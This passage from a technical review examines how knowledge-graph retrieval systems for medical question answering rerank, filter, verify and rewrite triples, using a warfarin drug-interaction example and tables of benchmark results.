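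| Question set | No graph | Graph, no reranking | Graph, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 50.0 | 56.5 | 57.9 |
| MedMCQA | 71.9 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| MMLU | 83.6 | 77.6 | 85.4 |
| QA4MRE | 62.9 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| Average | 67.1 | 70.6 | 72.6 |

Adding triples from the graph lowered accuracy on MMLU by six points, and reranking them reversed the loss. On QA4MRE, reranking lowered accuracy. Li and colleagues think question length explains the difference, because longer questions mention more entities, which bring in more noise. MMLU has the longest questions of the four datasets and QA4MRE the shortest. The other two datasets don't fit this explanation well. MedQA's questions are more than four times as long as MedMCQA's, but reranking raised accuracy by only 1.4 points on MedQA, compared with 4.2 on MedMCQA.

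The test sets are also very small. The QA4MRE scores fit a test of 35 questions. If so, reranking led to two fewer correct answers. The gain on MMLU appears to be three or four questions. The average gives each set equal weight, so changing a few answers could erase the two-point benefit.

Another problem is that the model may change triples while sorting them, as GPT-3.5 seems to have done in one of Li and colleagues' examples. The retrieved path includes the steps "entorhinal cortex is a part of brain" and "brain associates mouse with Alzheimer's disease". The reranked list contains a triple that attaches the second relation directly to the entorhinal cortex, and another, "temporal lobe affected by Alzheimer's disease", that isn't in the printed path. The answer was correct, but a system that presents such triples as graph facts would be misattributing them. Asking the model for the numbers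 of the chosen triples, instead of their text, would prevent this.

Reranking by relevance didn't make up for a bad graph either. Li and colleagues built a second, larger graph with a method that often linked unrelated entities. With this graph and the same reranker, average accuracy was 66.3%, slightly below that of GPT-3.5 with no graph.

HyKGE provides stronger evidence against this approach. When Jiang and colleagues replaced their small reranker with GPT-3.5, accuracy on MMCU-Medical fell from 49.65% to 42.72%, which is lower than with no reranker, and the average time per question rose from about 20 seconds to 33. They believe GPT-3.5 overlooked the useful chains in a long list and discarded them. Current models handle long lists much better, so the result may not apply to them.

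Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MedKGent*, use the same step with a much larger graph, extracted from ten million abstracts. The model ranks the one-hop triples around the question's entities and keeps five. With this graph, GPT-3.5's accuracy on MedQA rose from 59.9% to 68.3%. They didn't test the system without the reranker, and they used the same retrieval settings for both graphs when comparing theirs with an older medical graph, so neither result shows what the reranking contributes.

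### Frequency thresholds in medical dialogue

Some filters never compare a triple with the question. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Medical Dialogue Generation through Knowledge Refinement and Dynamic Prompt Adjustment*, built MedRef, a system that drafts a doctor's next reply in a conversation with a patient. It collects the triples around every medical entity mentioned so far and thins them out by frequency:

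1. Count how many times each entity appears in the collected triples.
2. Set a threshold τ to 1.
3. Keep a triple only if both its subject and its object appear at least τ times.
4. If more than M triples remain, raise τ by 1 and repeat step 3.

The idea suits a conversation because if a patient mentions several symptoms of one disease, that disease will appear in many of the triples and be kept.

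This filter works badly for the warfarin question. Among the six example triples, CYP2C9 appears five times, warfarin twice and everything else once. If M is 5, all six triples pass at τ = 1, one more than the limit. At τ = 2, only (warfarin, metabolised by, CYP2C9) is left, and the fact about metronidazole is lost. If the program recognised the Japanese name as the same drug, the duplicate would raise metronidazole's count to 2 and both of its triples would survive, keeping the answer path.

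MedRef also has a learned filter, which helps it predict which entities the reply should mention. During training, one encoder receives the entities in the doctor's real reply and another does not. A penalty pulls the second encoder's output towards the first's, so the second encoder learns to pick out useful knowledge without access to the reply.

Sun and colleagues report that their ablations support each part of MedRef. The metrics they use measure how closely a reply matches the real doctor's wording and whether it mentions the same medical entities. A reply could score well on both and still get the relation between a drug and a disease wrong.

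### Growing and pruning a subgraph

The systems so far collect a large set of triples and then cut it down. Zou and Wang (2026), in *Iterative Knowledge Graph Refinement and Integration for Medical Question Answering*, start small instead:

1. A medical retriever finds the five entities and five relations that best match the terms in the question.
2. Starting from the top entity, a small neural network estimates the relevance of each neighbour, and the system keeps five.
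3. It does the same for the neighbours of those five, and also adds entity pairs joined by the top relation.
4. A graph neural network, which computes each node's vector partly from its neighbours', represents every triple in this subgraph. A final layer turns each representation into a probability of keeping the triple.
5. The system writes the remaining triples as a numbered, indented list for the answering model.
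6. If a classifier judges the evidence insufficient, the process continues with the next entity and relation.

The pruning at step 4 decides separately whether to keep each triple, so the probability of a particular subgraph is the product of P(t) for each triple t kept and 1 − P(t) for each one dropped. Nothing in this formula ensures that the subgraph's connections are preserved, although Zou and Wang say they are. The pruning can drop one half of an answer path and keep the other.

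The answering model was Qwen3 8B, a small model from 2025. The table gives accuracy.

| System | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, no graph | 65.9 | 57.4 | 73.7 |
| Full system | 73.3 | 67.0 | 80.5 |
| Keeps every neighbour at steps 2 and 3 | 71.7 | 66.2 | 78.9 |
| Prunes by embedding similarity at step 4 | 71.9 | 65.9 | 79.1 |
| General retriever at step 1 | 72.8 | 66.5 | 79.9 |
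| Plain text at step 5 | 72.2 | 66.7 | 79.6 |

The full system gained 6.8 to 9.6 points over the bare model, but removing any single part lowers the gain by at most 1.6. Zou and Wang take these small drops as a sign of robustness, but the drops may also mean that the parts overlap. For instance, when the system keeps every neighbour, the pruning at step 4 can still remove the irrelevant ones. The ablation doesn't include a run with both filters switched off, so it doesn't show how much they contribute together.

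### GraphRAG-Filtering

GraphRAG-Filtering is the filtering half of Guo and colleagues' system, whose merging step was discussed earlier. It is based on the model's attention scores, the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt contributes to what the model computes next. Guo and colleagues averaged these scores for each retrieved path in a layer just past the middle of Llama 2, and found that paths containing the right answer had higher scores on average than paths that didn't.

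The filter has two stages:

1. Coarse filter. Keep each path p whose attention score a(p) is at least τ. Guo and colleagues give τ as "top 40" to "top 50", so it seems to work as a cut by rank and not as a fixed score.
2. Fine filter. Ask a language model to evaluate the paths that remain. It picks those it considers good enough, with no preset threshold.

The prompt then lists the paths in two groups. Those that passed both stages go under the heading "High Priority Paths", and those that passed only the first go under "Additional Paths". The second stage therefore removes nothing from the prompt, and a path that the model wrongly rejects is still there to read. (In Guo and colleagues' sample prompt, the path with the answer appears under both headings, although by their definition no path should.)

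They compared this with two common filters. One keeps the paths most similar to the question. The other uses PageRank, a web search method that ranks a node highly if other highly ranked nodes link to it. Like MedRef's frequency count, PageRank favours well-connected entities regardless of the question. The table shows results on WebQSP with three retrievers.

| Retriever and score | No filter | Similarity | PageRank | GraphRAG-Filtering |
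|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, Hit | 86.73 | 85.50 | 85.44 | 87.40 |
| RoG, F1 | 70.75 | 69.38 | 69.60 | 73.41 |
| GNN-RAG, Hit | 90.11 | 89.68 | 89.18 | 91.28 |
| GNN-RAG, F1 | 73.25 | 72.17 | 71.92 | 74.74 |
| SubgraphRAG, Hit | 76.90 | 72.72 | 61.79 | 81.01 |
| SubgraphRAG, F1 | 64.65 | 59.98 | 50.65 | 68.40 |

The similarity and PageRank filters lowered every score in the table and every score on CWQ. They hurt SubgraphRAG most, with PageRank lowering its Hit score by 15 points. This may be because SubgraphRAG supplies single triples, while the other two supply whole paths. Removing a path leaves the other paths complete, but removing a triple can break a chain and make the rest of it useless.

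The comparison may be unfair to the simpler filters. Guo and colleagues don't report how many paths each filter removed. If the similarity filter kept ten paths and GraphRAG-Filtering kept 40 under two headings, the difference in results could come from how many paths each kept rather than how well it chose them. A fair test would have every filter keep the same number of paths.

### Is it really removing noise?

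Guo and colleagues also applied the filter after adding 30 irrelevant and incorrect paths to RoG's material. It raised F1 from 68.81 to 73.01 on WebQSP and from 53.72 to 55.67 on CWQ, which they present as evidence that it counters noise. But the filter also raised F1 without the added paths, so a better test would be to compare how much those paths lower F1 with and without the filter.

| Points lost to 30 bad paths | Without filter | With filter |
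|---|---|---|
| WebQSP Hit | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| WebQSP F1 | 1.94 | 0.40 |
| CWQ Hit | 1.42 | 1.95 |
| CWQ F1 | 1.23 | 1.58 |

The filter gave substantial protection against added noise on only one of the four measures. On CWQ, adding bad paths lowered performance slightly more with the filter than without it. So some of the filter's benefit must come from something other than resistance to added noise. Putting the best paths first, under a heading that marks them as important, might help a small model even if every other path stayed in the prompt. Guo and colleagues could have tested this by reordering the paths without removing any.

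The method also needs the model's attention scores, so it works with open models but not with those available only through a company's API.

### The cost of dropping one triple

Every filter makes mistakes, and longer paths are more likely to lose a necessary triple. If a filter keeps each necessary triple 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it would lose at least one triple from a path of four about 19% of the time.

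How accurate a filter must be depends on how far the score drops when the filter removes evidence the model needs. The 30 bad paths lowered RoG's F1 on WebQSP by 1.94 points, so a perfect noise filter would gain about two points there. In Canedo's experiments, replacing the whole subgraph lowered scores by about 40 points, even when models could use their own knowledge. At those rates, a filter that removed all the noise would still lower the score overall if it lost the evidence for more than 5% of questions. Losing one triple usually does less harm. It lowered RoG's score on WebQSP by 11 points in Zhou and colleagues' test, which would raise the limit to about 17%. These limits are rough because they combine results from different models and metrics.

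Simple filters can easily exceed either limit. When KAPING kept only ten triples, it lost the answer to more than a third of the Mintaka questions whose answers were among its one-hop facts.

Moving doubtful triples lower in the prompt is therefore safer than deleting them, and where the retriever supplies paths, it is safer to keep or drop each path whole.

### Is filtering worth it for a strong model?

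Most of the gains in this section come from models that are now old: GPT-3.5 in HyKGE and DALK, Llama 2 in GraphRAG-Filtering, and GPT-4 and Llama 2 in KG-Rank. Zou and Wang's model is newer but small. In Canedo's 2026 tests with much stronger models, irrelevant triples did no measurable harm.

The two sets of results are compatible because Canedo's prompts always contained the answer path, while the systems in this section had to find it. Their gains include questions where better ranking brought the path into the prompt. A strong model still needs ranking when an entity has thousands of triples. But once the path is in a prompt of up to a few hundred triples, removing more of the other triples probably won't raise a strong model's accuracy by much. This conclusion doesn't extend to weaker models or very long prompts.

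Filtering also shortens prompts, which makes them cost less and run faster even if accuracy doesn't improve. If triples are as long as Canedo's, cutting 200 to ten would save roughly 2,400 tokens per question. The saving disappears if a large model does the filtering, because that model has to process all 200.

Filtering may also improve citations, since unrelated triples made the citations of Canedo's models slightly less faithful. A doctor checking the evidence behind an answer can read ten triples, but is unlikely to read 200.

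## Checking whether the facts are correct

A relevance filter can't identify a false triple like (cefalexin, inhibits, CYP2C9), because the triple is as relevant to the warfarin question as the true one about metronidazole. Telling them apart requires another source of information, such as the text a triple came from, a second graph, or what a model learned about pharmacology in training.

### How errors enter graphs built from text

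Many GraphRAG systems build their graph from documents instead of starting from a curated one like UMLS. A program cuts the documents into chunks, and a language model extracts triples from each chunk separately.

An extracted triple may have the right entities but the wrong relation. In *Repair Before Reinforce*, Fonseka and Jha (2026) used an extraction system called GraphMERT to build a graph about gastroparesis, a disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly. One passage describes the disorder as "characterized by delayed gastric emptying". From this, GraphMERT extracted the triple (delayed gastric emptying, is interpreted by, gastroparesis), whose relation makes little sense.

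Extraction can also omit the conditions on a fact. The same passage lists vomiting as a symptom but includes the caveat that severe symptoms don't always occur with measurably slow emptying. The triple (vomiting, associated finding of, delayed gastric emptying) omits that caveat. Extraction can also lose a dose or a patient group, unless the system keeps the source text alongside the triple.

A third error is to store one entity under several names. In *Less is More*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a graph with separate nodes for "LLMs", "LLM", "llms", "Large Language Models" and the Spanish "modelos de lenguaje grandes". Popular systems merge entities by simple string matching, which misses most such variants. Duplicates take up space in the prompt and can also break the path to an answer. If one chunk yields (warfarin, metabolised by, CYP2C9) and another yields (metronidazole,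 inhibits, cytochrome P450 2C9), the two triples share no node, so a search that follows links from warfarin won't reach metronidazole.

### Graphs built from unreliable documents

Even perfect extraction copies a document's false claims into the graph. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* measured how this affects answer accuracy. For each question, GPT-4o mini turned five retrieved documents into a small graph, and either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o mini answered from it. The table compares accuracy with the plain documents, with the graph and nearly the same prompt, and with the graph and the best of four prompts. The first two rows are for questions that require combining several documents.

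| Documents | GPT-3.5: text | Graph, similar prompt | Graph, best prompt | GPT-4o mini: text | Graph, similar prompt | Graph, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 55.0 | 83.8 | 86.9 | 82.0 | 79.8 | 87.9 |
| 40% noisy | 34.0 | 71.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 73.0 | 83.0 |
| False facts | 9.0 | 1.0 | 24.2 | 71.0 | 11.1 | 35.4 |

When 40% of the documents were noisy, GPT-3.5, the weaker model, gained up to 44 points with the graph, while GPT-4o mini gained up to three. But GPT-4o mini built the graphs for both, so part of GPT-3.5's gain may come from having a stronger model read the documents first. Under the similar prompt, the graph lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy in every row, so its gains in the first two rows probably came more from the prompt than from the graph.

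The last row is more worrying. Without any documents, the two models answered 93% and 96% of these questions correctly. GPT-4o mini scored 71% when it read the false documents as text, but at most 35.4% when it read a graph made from them, possibly because extraction gives false claims the same form as true ones and removes wording that might have helped the model recognize them as false. The size of the drop is uncertain, though, because the scores are inconsistent. With the prompt that reached 35.4%, the model also detected errors in 100% of cases and corrected 86% of those, which should have produced much higher accuracy.

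### Merging duplicates and scoring triples

DEG-RAG, the system that Zheng and colleagues propose, cleans a graph before anyone asks a question:

1. Divide the entities into blocks, so that the program doesn't have to compare every possible pair. By default, entities with similar descriptions go into the same block.
2. Within each block, match entities whose embeddings are close.
3. From each set of matches, pick one entity at random and move the relations and descriptions of the others to it.
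4. Have a language model score each triple from 0 to 1 for accuracy, relevance, specificity and logical coherence, and delete triples that score below 0.2.

Blocking by entity type (such as person or organisation) worked better than the default. Merging duplicates usually worked better than linking them as synonyms, which leaves the graph redundant and its paths longer.

DEG-RAG's main weakness is that it merges entities to meet a quota. In the main experiments, every graph lost 40% of its entities, regardless of how many were duplicates. In a computer science graph, DEG-RAG sensibly merged "ARIME methodology" into "ARIMA model", but it also merged naive Bayes and support vector machines into "Decision Tree", which are three different methods. A bad merge creates false facts. If DEG-RAG merged cefalexin with metronidazole because both are antibiotics, the true triple about metronidazole would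 become a false one about cefalexin.

The 16 graphs shrank a lot, losing between 26% and 62% of their relations. LightRAG was one of the four GraphRAG systems tested, and its graph of agricultural texts went from 21,131 entities to 12,679 and from 23,102 relations to 15,548. However, prompts didn't get shorter. LightRAG's prompts changed by about 2% in either direction on three of the document collections and grew by 22% on the fourth.

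### Does a graph need merging to be useful?

Zheng and colleagues also offer the proposition that, without entity merging, a graph retriever reduces to ordinary retrieval. They assume that both systems build prompts and generate answers the same way, that the ordinary retriever picks chunks by relevance, and that the graph retriever picks triples or subgraphs by matching entities to the question.

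If every mention of an entity remains a separate node, no triple connects entities extracted from different chunks. The graph then consists of one disconnected piece per chunk. Choosing among the pieces is equivalent to choosing among the chunks, so the graph adds no links between documents.

They describe this as an intuitive argument, not a formal proof. It holds only if nodes with exactly the same name also stay separate, but existing systems already merge identical names, which is enough to connect two chunks that both mention "warfarin". So the argument shows that some merging is necessary, but not that a system must merge synonyms or remove 40% of its entities. It also treats a chunk's triples as equivalent to the chunk, although extraction discards much of the text. The proposition doesn't apply to UMLS, where each concept has one identifier from the start.

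### What DEG-RAG's results measure

The table shows the percentage of comparisons the cleaned graph won overall, not its accuracy. For each question, a language model compared an answer from the original graph with one from the cleaned graph, judged which was more comprehensive, more diverse and more helpful to the reader's understanding, and then picked an overall winner.

| Documents | LightRAG | HippoRAG | GraphRAG, local search | GraphRAG, global search |
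|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 57.6 | 51.8 | 52.8 | 52.6 |
| Computer science | 58.4 | 50.4 | 53.2 | 51.8 |
| Legal | 51.6 | 50.0 | 55.2 | 52.4 |
| Mixed | 54.0 | 51.6 | 57.6 | 50.6 |

Each collection had only 125 questions. The judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and if its two verdicts usually agree, a win rate would have to reach about 59% to stand out clearly from chance. None does. But the cleaned graph came out ahead in 15 of the 16 comparisons and tied in the other, so there is probably a small real benefit. (For LightRAG on legal documents, another table in the paper gives 57.6% for what appears to be the same comparison.)

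None of the criteria measures whether an answer is true. Zheng and colleagues found that they could remove 70% of the entities from the legal and mixed graphs without lowering the win rate below 50%, which they interpret as robustness to excessive merging. The result could also mean that the judge doesn't detect false facts, since merging on that scale must combine many distinct entities. In their ablation, scoring the triples contributed less than merging, so DEG-RAG provides little evidence that the correctness check itself improves answers.

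### Checking a model's facts against a medical graph

DEG-RAG uses a model to check a graph. KGARevion does the reverse, as Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *KGAREVION*:

1. Generate. A language model picks out the medical concepts in a question and proposes triples from its own knowledge, one to three for each answer option.
2. Review. A fine-tuned version of the model labels each triple true or false.
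3. Revise. The original model rewrites the rejected triples, which go back to Review for up to k rounds.
4. Answer. The original model answers from the accepted triples.

In Review, a trained model judges the triple instead of looking it up. Su and colleagues trained this model on PrimeKG, giving it vectors that represent each entity's and relation's place in the graph, so it can judge links that the graph doesn't contain, which aren't necessarily false. If either entity is missing from the graph, KGARevion treats the triple as "incomplete knowledge" and keeps it. The answering model can therefore receive an unchecked claim about a drug that isn't in the graph, along with the triples that passed Review.

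The table shows multiple-choice accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B. MedDDx has 1,769 questions, many about diagnoses and drugs, with wrong options that closely resemble the right one.

| Question set | Model alone | Unchecked triples | With Review | With Review and one round of Revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | 67.7 | 69.5 | 71.6 | 73.4 |
| MedQA | 56.3 | 54.6 | 57.3 | 61.8 |
| PubMedQA | 59.6 | 56.0 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
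| BioASQ | 68.7 | 73.6 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| MedDDx Basic | 43.4 | 29.8 | 39.2 | 48.3 |
| MedDDx Intermediate | 36.8 | 29.9 | 33.7 | 45.7 |
| MedDDx Expert | 30.6 | 32.7 | 35.2 | 40.9 |

Unchecked triples made the model worse on four of the seven sets. Review helped on all seven, by an average of 3.2 points. Su and colleagues put its benefit at 9%, which must be a relative figure. But the model with Review and no Revise still did worse than the model alone on three sets. Revise added more, an average of 5.7 points.

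Revise also creates a risk that the loop will try one answer after another until the reviewing model accepts one. In one example, the question is which of four similar genes has a certain interaction. Review rejects a triple about the gene HSPA1A, and Revise replaces it with the same claim about HSPA1B, another of the four options. If the reviewing model wrongly accepted 10% of false triples and its mistakes were independent, a false claim would get through within three attempts 27% of the time.

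The MedDDx gains may also overstate the method's value. Those questions come from STaRK-Prime, a set built on PrimeKG, so they favor a reviewing model trained on the same graph. AfriMed-QA, a set of questions from African health professionals, is a more independent test. On its expert questions, KGARevion improved on Llama's 55.5% by 5.2% and on GPT-4 Turbo's 65.0% by 4.6%. Across the other sets, the average gain was 7% for Llama 3.1 8B but only 2% for GPT-4 Turbo.

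### Restricting reasoning to a region

*ReGraM* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the graph both as evidence and for checking. It breaks a question into up to three parts and selects a region of 15 PrimeKG triples for each, ranked by relevance and variety. If the region supplies at least ten facts, the model answers from those alone. With one to nine facts, the model may propose further triples, but only between entities already in the region. A reviewing model scores these proposals, and rejected ones can be revised up to twice. With no facts, the model answers from general knowledge and marks the answer as such.

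The check covers only triples that the model proposes. If PrimeKG itself contained the false claim about cefalexin, ReGraM would accept it as evidence.

Lee and colleagues report that their method raised average multiple-choice accuracy from KGARevion's 46.2% to 54.2%, and average short-answer accuracy from 31.5% to 36.0%. Short-answer accuracy on PubMedQA fell by 8.8 points, which they attribute to sparse evidence in the graph. The larger problem is that their rerun of KGARevion, the baseline, scored far below the original results, although both used Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy.

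| Question set | Llama alone, Su and colleagues | KGARevion, Su and colleagues | KGARevion, Lee and colleagues | ReGraM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 56.3 | 61.8 | 51.7 | 54.4 |
| MMLU-Med | 67.7 | 73.4 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| PubMedQA | 59.6 | 61.9 | 54.8 | 64.9 |
| MedDDx Basic | 43.4 | 48.3 | 38.8 | 47.1 |
| MedDDx Intermediate | 36.8 | 45.7 | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| MedDDx Expert | 30.6 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 45.9 |

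ReGraM scores lower than the original KGARevion results on four of the six sets, and lower than Llama alone on MedQA and MMLU-Med. Lee and colleagues ran the model in a compressed 4-bit form, which may explain some of the gap. They compared ReGraM only with KGARevion, so their results don't show whether ReGraM beats the same compressed model with no graph.

Removing the reviewing model lowered short-answer accuracy from 51.0% to 24.3% on MedQA and from 65.5% to 41.7% on MMLU-Med, but raised it from 20.8% to 27.7% on MedDDx Expert. The paper summarizes the effect as a fall from 36.0% to 33.2%, but the first figure is an average over seven datasets and the second is an average over only four. On those four datasets, average accuracy fell from 45.5% to 33.2%.

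These ablations need some caution, because several results look more like malfunctions than the effect of losing knowledge. When Lee and colleagues removed the step that classifies a question's medical domain, short-answer accuracy on MedQA fell to 2.9%. When they also removed the step that splits questions into parts, it rose to 12.2%.

### Auditing a graph through a model's mistakes

Fonseka and Jha put facts into a model's weights instead of its prompt. They trained Qwen3 14B on questions generated from two graphs, one about gastroparesis and one about diabetes, with about 6,000 triples each. In one version, each question came from a single triple. In the other, each question also drew on related triples from the same passage.

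After this training, the model answered a new question about every triple. A judge, Qwen3.6 27B, examined each failure and decided whether the triple was invalid, the question was bad or the model lacked the knowledge. If the model lacked the knowledge, it trained on extra questions about the triple. If it still failed after three attempts, a second judge, Qwen3 32B, reviewed the case.

| Graph and version | Failed questions | Invalid, first judge | Invalid, second judge | Valid but never learned |
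|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroparesis, single triples | 165 | 10 | 35 | 30 |
| Gastroparesis, with context | 243 | 16 | 33 | 47 |
| Diabetes, single triples | 140 | 34 | 7 | 20 |
| Diabetes, with context | 184 | 36 | 25 | 32 |

The judges flagged about 1% of triples or fewer, but this isn't an estimate of the graphs' error rate, because they saw mainly the triples that the model still got wrong after training on all of them. If the model had learned that cefalexin inhibits CYP2C9, it would have given the expected answer and the triple would not have been audited. The procedure therefore misses false facts that the model learns. The final accuracy of 100% on single facts is also not very informative, because it excludes the triples that the model never learned.

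The models were then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and reasoning that mentioned the entities on the right path. Models that had first gone through the repair process scored 1.7 to 3.7 points higher on questions of three to five hops. For the diabetes model with context, five-hop accuracy was 93.95% with repair and 90.21% without.

With 8,000 questions per test, differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. But repair also involved nine or ten rounds of extra training, and the judges excluded at most 1.6% of the triples, so the extra training more likely caused most of the gain. The test questions also came from the same graphs, so an answer based on a false triple would count as correct.

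### Can a model judge facts it may not know?

All of these methods rely at some point on a model to judge whether a fact is true. A current frontier model can recall much more pharmacology than Llama 3.1 8B and would probably reject the claim about cefalexin. Rejecting such claims is useful because a false triple can override a correct answer. But a graph adds most when it holds facts that the model can't recall or work out, and the model is least able to judge those facts.

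In DEG-RAG's own examples, plausible but obscure facts fail the check. One triple names a Michael Scott as a defendant in a lawsuit by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The judge gave it 0.1, on the grounds that Michael Scott is a character in the television series *The Office*. It also gave 0.1 to a triple that lists "Turtle" as a borrower in a financial agreement, reasoning that turtles don't borrow money. The judge saw the triples without the documents and had to decide whether each one "belongs to commonsense knowledge", a test that few facts about a particular lawsuit or loan would pass.

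Wrongly rejected triples add up because most triples in a decent graph are true. Suppose 50 of 1,000 triples are false, and a judge catches 80% of the false ones but also rejects 5% of the true ones. It would delete 40 false triples and about 48 true ones. The deleted true triples would tend to be rare facts, which are the hardest for the answering model to supply from memory.

Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two judges each miss 10% of false triples and their errors are independent, both will miss 1%. That figure can rise to 10% if they make the same errors, and models from one family, trained on similar text, are likely to have some errors in common. KGARevion's reviewing model is a fine-tuned copy of the model that proposes the triples. Fonseka and Jha used Qwen models both as judges and as the model under training, and their second judge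 was also one of the two graders that had approved the questions. They acknowledge that the judges' decisions may reflect biases specific to those models.

Checking against a graph avoids some of this, but graphs have gaps. Lee and colleagues put PrimeKG's coverage at 68% for questions about drugs and therapy and only 16% for questions about diseases and symptoms. Graphs also go out of date. PrimeKG dates from 2023, so a reviewing model trained on it may reject an interaction that researchers discovered later, or approve a use that regulators have since withdrawn. KGARevion's exception for missing entities doesn't solve this. It would let through any claim about a drug approved in 2026, true or false, and the model could still reject a newly discovered interaction between two older drugs.

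The graph's vocabulary can also be too coarse. KGARevion's prompt allows 18 relations, and "inhibits" isn't one of them. The closest is "enzyme", which doesn't distinguish a drug that blocks CYP2C9 from one that CYP2C9 breaks down, and the warfarin question depends on that distinction.

For graphs built from text, a safer check would show the judge the passage behind each triple and ask whether the passage supports it. This tests reading, which models do well, instead of memory. The passages would have identified Michael Scott as a defendant and shown the missing caution about vomiting. This check wouldn't expose a false claim in the document itself. Finding one requires an independent and more recent source.

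## Rewriting triples as sentences

KAPING puts the triples it has chosen into the prompt unchanged. Other systems first convert them into sentences or a summary, a step called knowledge rewriting. Researchers disagree about whether rewriting helps, partly because the term covers four operations that treat the facts quite differently.

### Four operations on the same facts

The table applies each operation to the warfarin question. The wording is invented, including the source sentence in the last row.

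| Operation | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| None (linearised triples) | (warfarin, metabolised by, CYP2C9), (metronidazole, inhibits, CYP2C9) |
| Changing the syntax | {"warfarin": {"metabolised by": "CYP2C9"}, "metronidazole": {"inhibits": "CYP2C9"}} |
| Turning each triple into a sentence | CYP2C9 breaks down warfarin. Metronidazole inhibits CYP2C9. |
| Summarising for the question | Metronidazole inhibits the enzyme that breaks down warfarin, so it is the likelier of the two to raise the risk of bleeding. |
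| Restoring context | (metronidazole, inhibits, CYP2C9), source: "Liver cells grown in the laboratory made less CYP2C9 after exposure to metronidazole." |

Changing the syntax or writing one sentence per triple doesn't change the facts if the program does it correctly, so it can help only by making them easier to read. A summary leaves out triples that seem irrelevant and often draws a conclusion, so it filters the facts and does part of the answering model's job. Restoring context adds information that the graph doesn't contain.

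If a study finds that text works better than triples, the improvement could come from better wording, better filtering or extra facts. MKG-Rank's conversion step, for example, rewrites triples as sentences but also summarises and translates them.

### Triples against fluent text

Dai and colleagues gave ChatGPT and two Vicuna models the same subgraphs in four forms: shuffled triples, triples joined into chains, sentences produced by fixed rules, and fluent text from MVP, a model trained to turn data into prose. Shuffled triples generally did best, and scores tended to fall as the input became more like fluent text. The form affected accuracy more than the number of surrounding facts did.

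MVP may have garbled some of the facts, so a second experiment used text written by people: 800 Wikipedia documents from the DocRED collection and 523 biomedical abstracts from the ChemDisGene collection. Human annotators had already listed the triples in each document. For each question, the model got either the document or its triples in random order. The table shows exact-match accuracy for three of the five models.

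| Questions | ChatGPT: text | Triples | GPT-4: text | Triples | Vicuna 13B: text | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocRED, 1 hop | 55.25 | 73.38 | 59.16 | 75.48 | 47.62 | 73.26 |
| DocRED, 2 hops | 14.25 | 19.88 | 19.37 | 22.96 | 15.37 | 16.38 |
| DocRED, 3 hops | 14.00 | 18.25 | 17.68 | 25.27 | 13.87 | 14.75 |
| ChemDisGene, 1 hop | 43.47 | 57.54 | 46.69 | 60.89 | 38.05 | 45.55 |

Triples won all 30 comparisons across the five models. Dai and colleagues conclude that models do better with unordered triples than with natural language, but the experiment compares a whole document, much of it irrelevant to the question, with a list of facts that people extracted from it. For the warfarin question, this would be like giving one model the two triples on the answer path and another the drug's full prescribing information. The first model would have an easier task even if both handled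 sentences and triples equally well.

The questions also favour triples, because Dai and colleagues made them by filling templates with entities from the triples, so no question could depend on a condition that the document states but the triples leave out. A fairer test would restate only the annotated triples in careful sentences and use questions written by someone who had seen neither version.

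They also measured the Vicuna models' attention to the words of the correct answer. When a prompt contained both forms, Vicuna 13B's average attention score for those words on LC-QuAD 2.0 was 2.57 in the triples and 1.40 in MVP's text. This fits the accuracy results, but it doesn't show that the extra attention caused the better answers.

### A rewriter trained for the task

Wu, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieve-Rewrite-Answer*, reached the opposite conclusion with a system that works in three steps:

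1. Retrieve. One classifier predicts how many hops the question needs, and another predicts the relation at each hop. The system follows the most probable chains of relations and keeps up to five paths.
2. Rewrite. A fine-tuned language model turns each path into a short text. It doesn't see the question, so this is closer to sentence conversion than to summarising.
3. Answer. The answering model gets the texts and the question.

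To train the rewriter, the researchers had ChatGPT write texts from the triples needed for each training question. They kept a text only if ChatGPT gave a correct answer when given the question and that text.

They then compared several forms of the same retrieved facts on 14,872 two-hop film questions from the MetaQA dataset. The table gives Hit scores. MTL is a variant of MVP with less training.

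| Facts in the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.31 | 34.08 | 60.58 |
| Triples | 96.98 | 96.78 | 93.19 |
| Text from MTL | 86.32 | 87.18 | 80.66 |
| Text from MVP | 96.13 | 98.04 | 92.91 |
| Text from the fine-tuned rewriter (Llama 2 13B) | 97.77 | 99.07 | 97.63 |

Turning triples into sentences does not by itself explain the improvement, because MVP's text did about as well as triples and MTL's did much worse. When Llama 2 13B was given the fine-tuned rewriter's text instead of triples, 459 of its wrong answers became right and 119 of its right answers became wrong. With MTL's text, 1,761 right answers became wrong.

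These were also easy conditions for a rewriter. MetaQA's graph has only nine relations, and the rewriter trained on questions from the same set. The paper reports much larger gains over KAPING on WebQSP, such as a rise from 24.91% to 79.36% for one T5 model. But that comparison is between a retriever trained on WebQSP questions and an untrained one, so it is weak evidence about the effect of wording.

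### Alternating reasoning with summarising

A rewriter that sees the question can also leave facts out. EFSUM (Ko and colleagues, 2024) summarises the triples relevant to the question and trains its summariser on pairs of better and worse summaries. Wu, Huang and colleagues developed another method, CoTKR (2024). They explain that a summary written in one go can miss facts that a complex question needs.

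CoTKR (short for Chain-of-Thought Enhanced Knowledge Rewriting) alternates between two operations. At step t, the rewriter R produces

- a reasoning step, rₜ = R(q, G, Xₜ₋₁), which says what information the question still requires
- a summary, kₜ = R(q, G, Xₜ₋₁, rₜ), which states that information using the triples

Here q is the question, G is the retrieved subgraph, and Xₜ₋₁ is everything the rewriter has written so far. For the warfarin question, the output might look like this:

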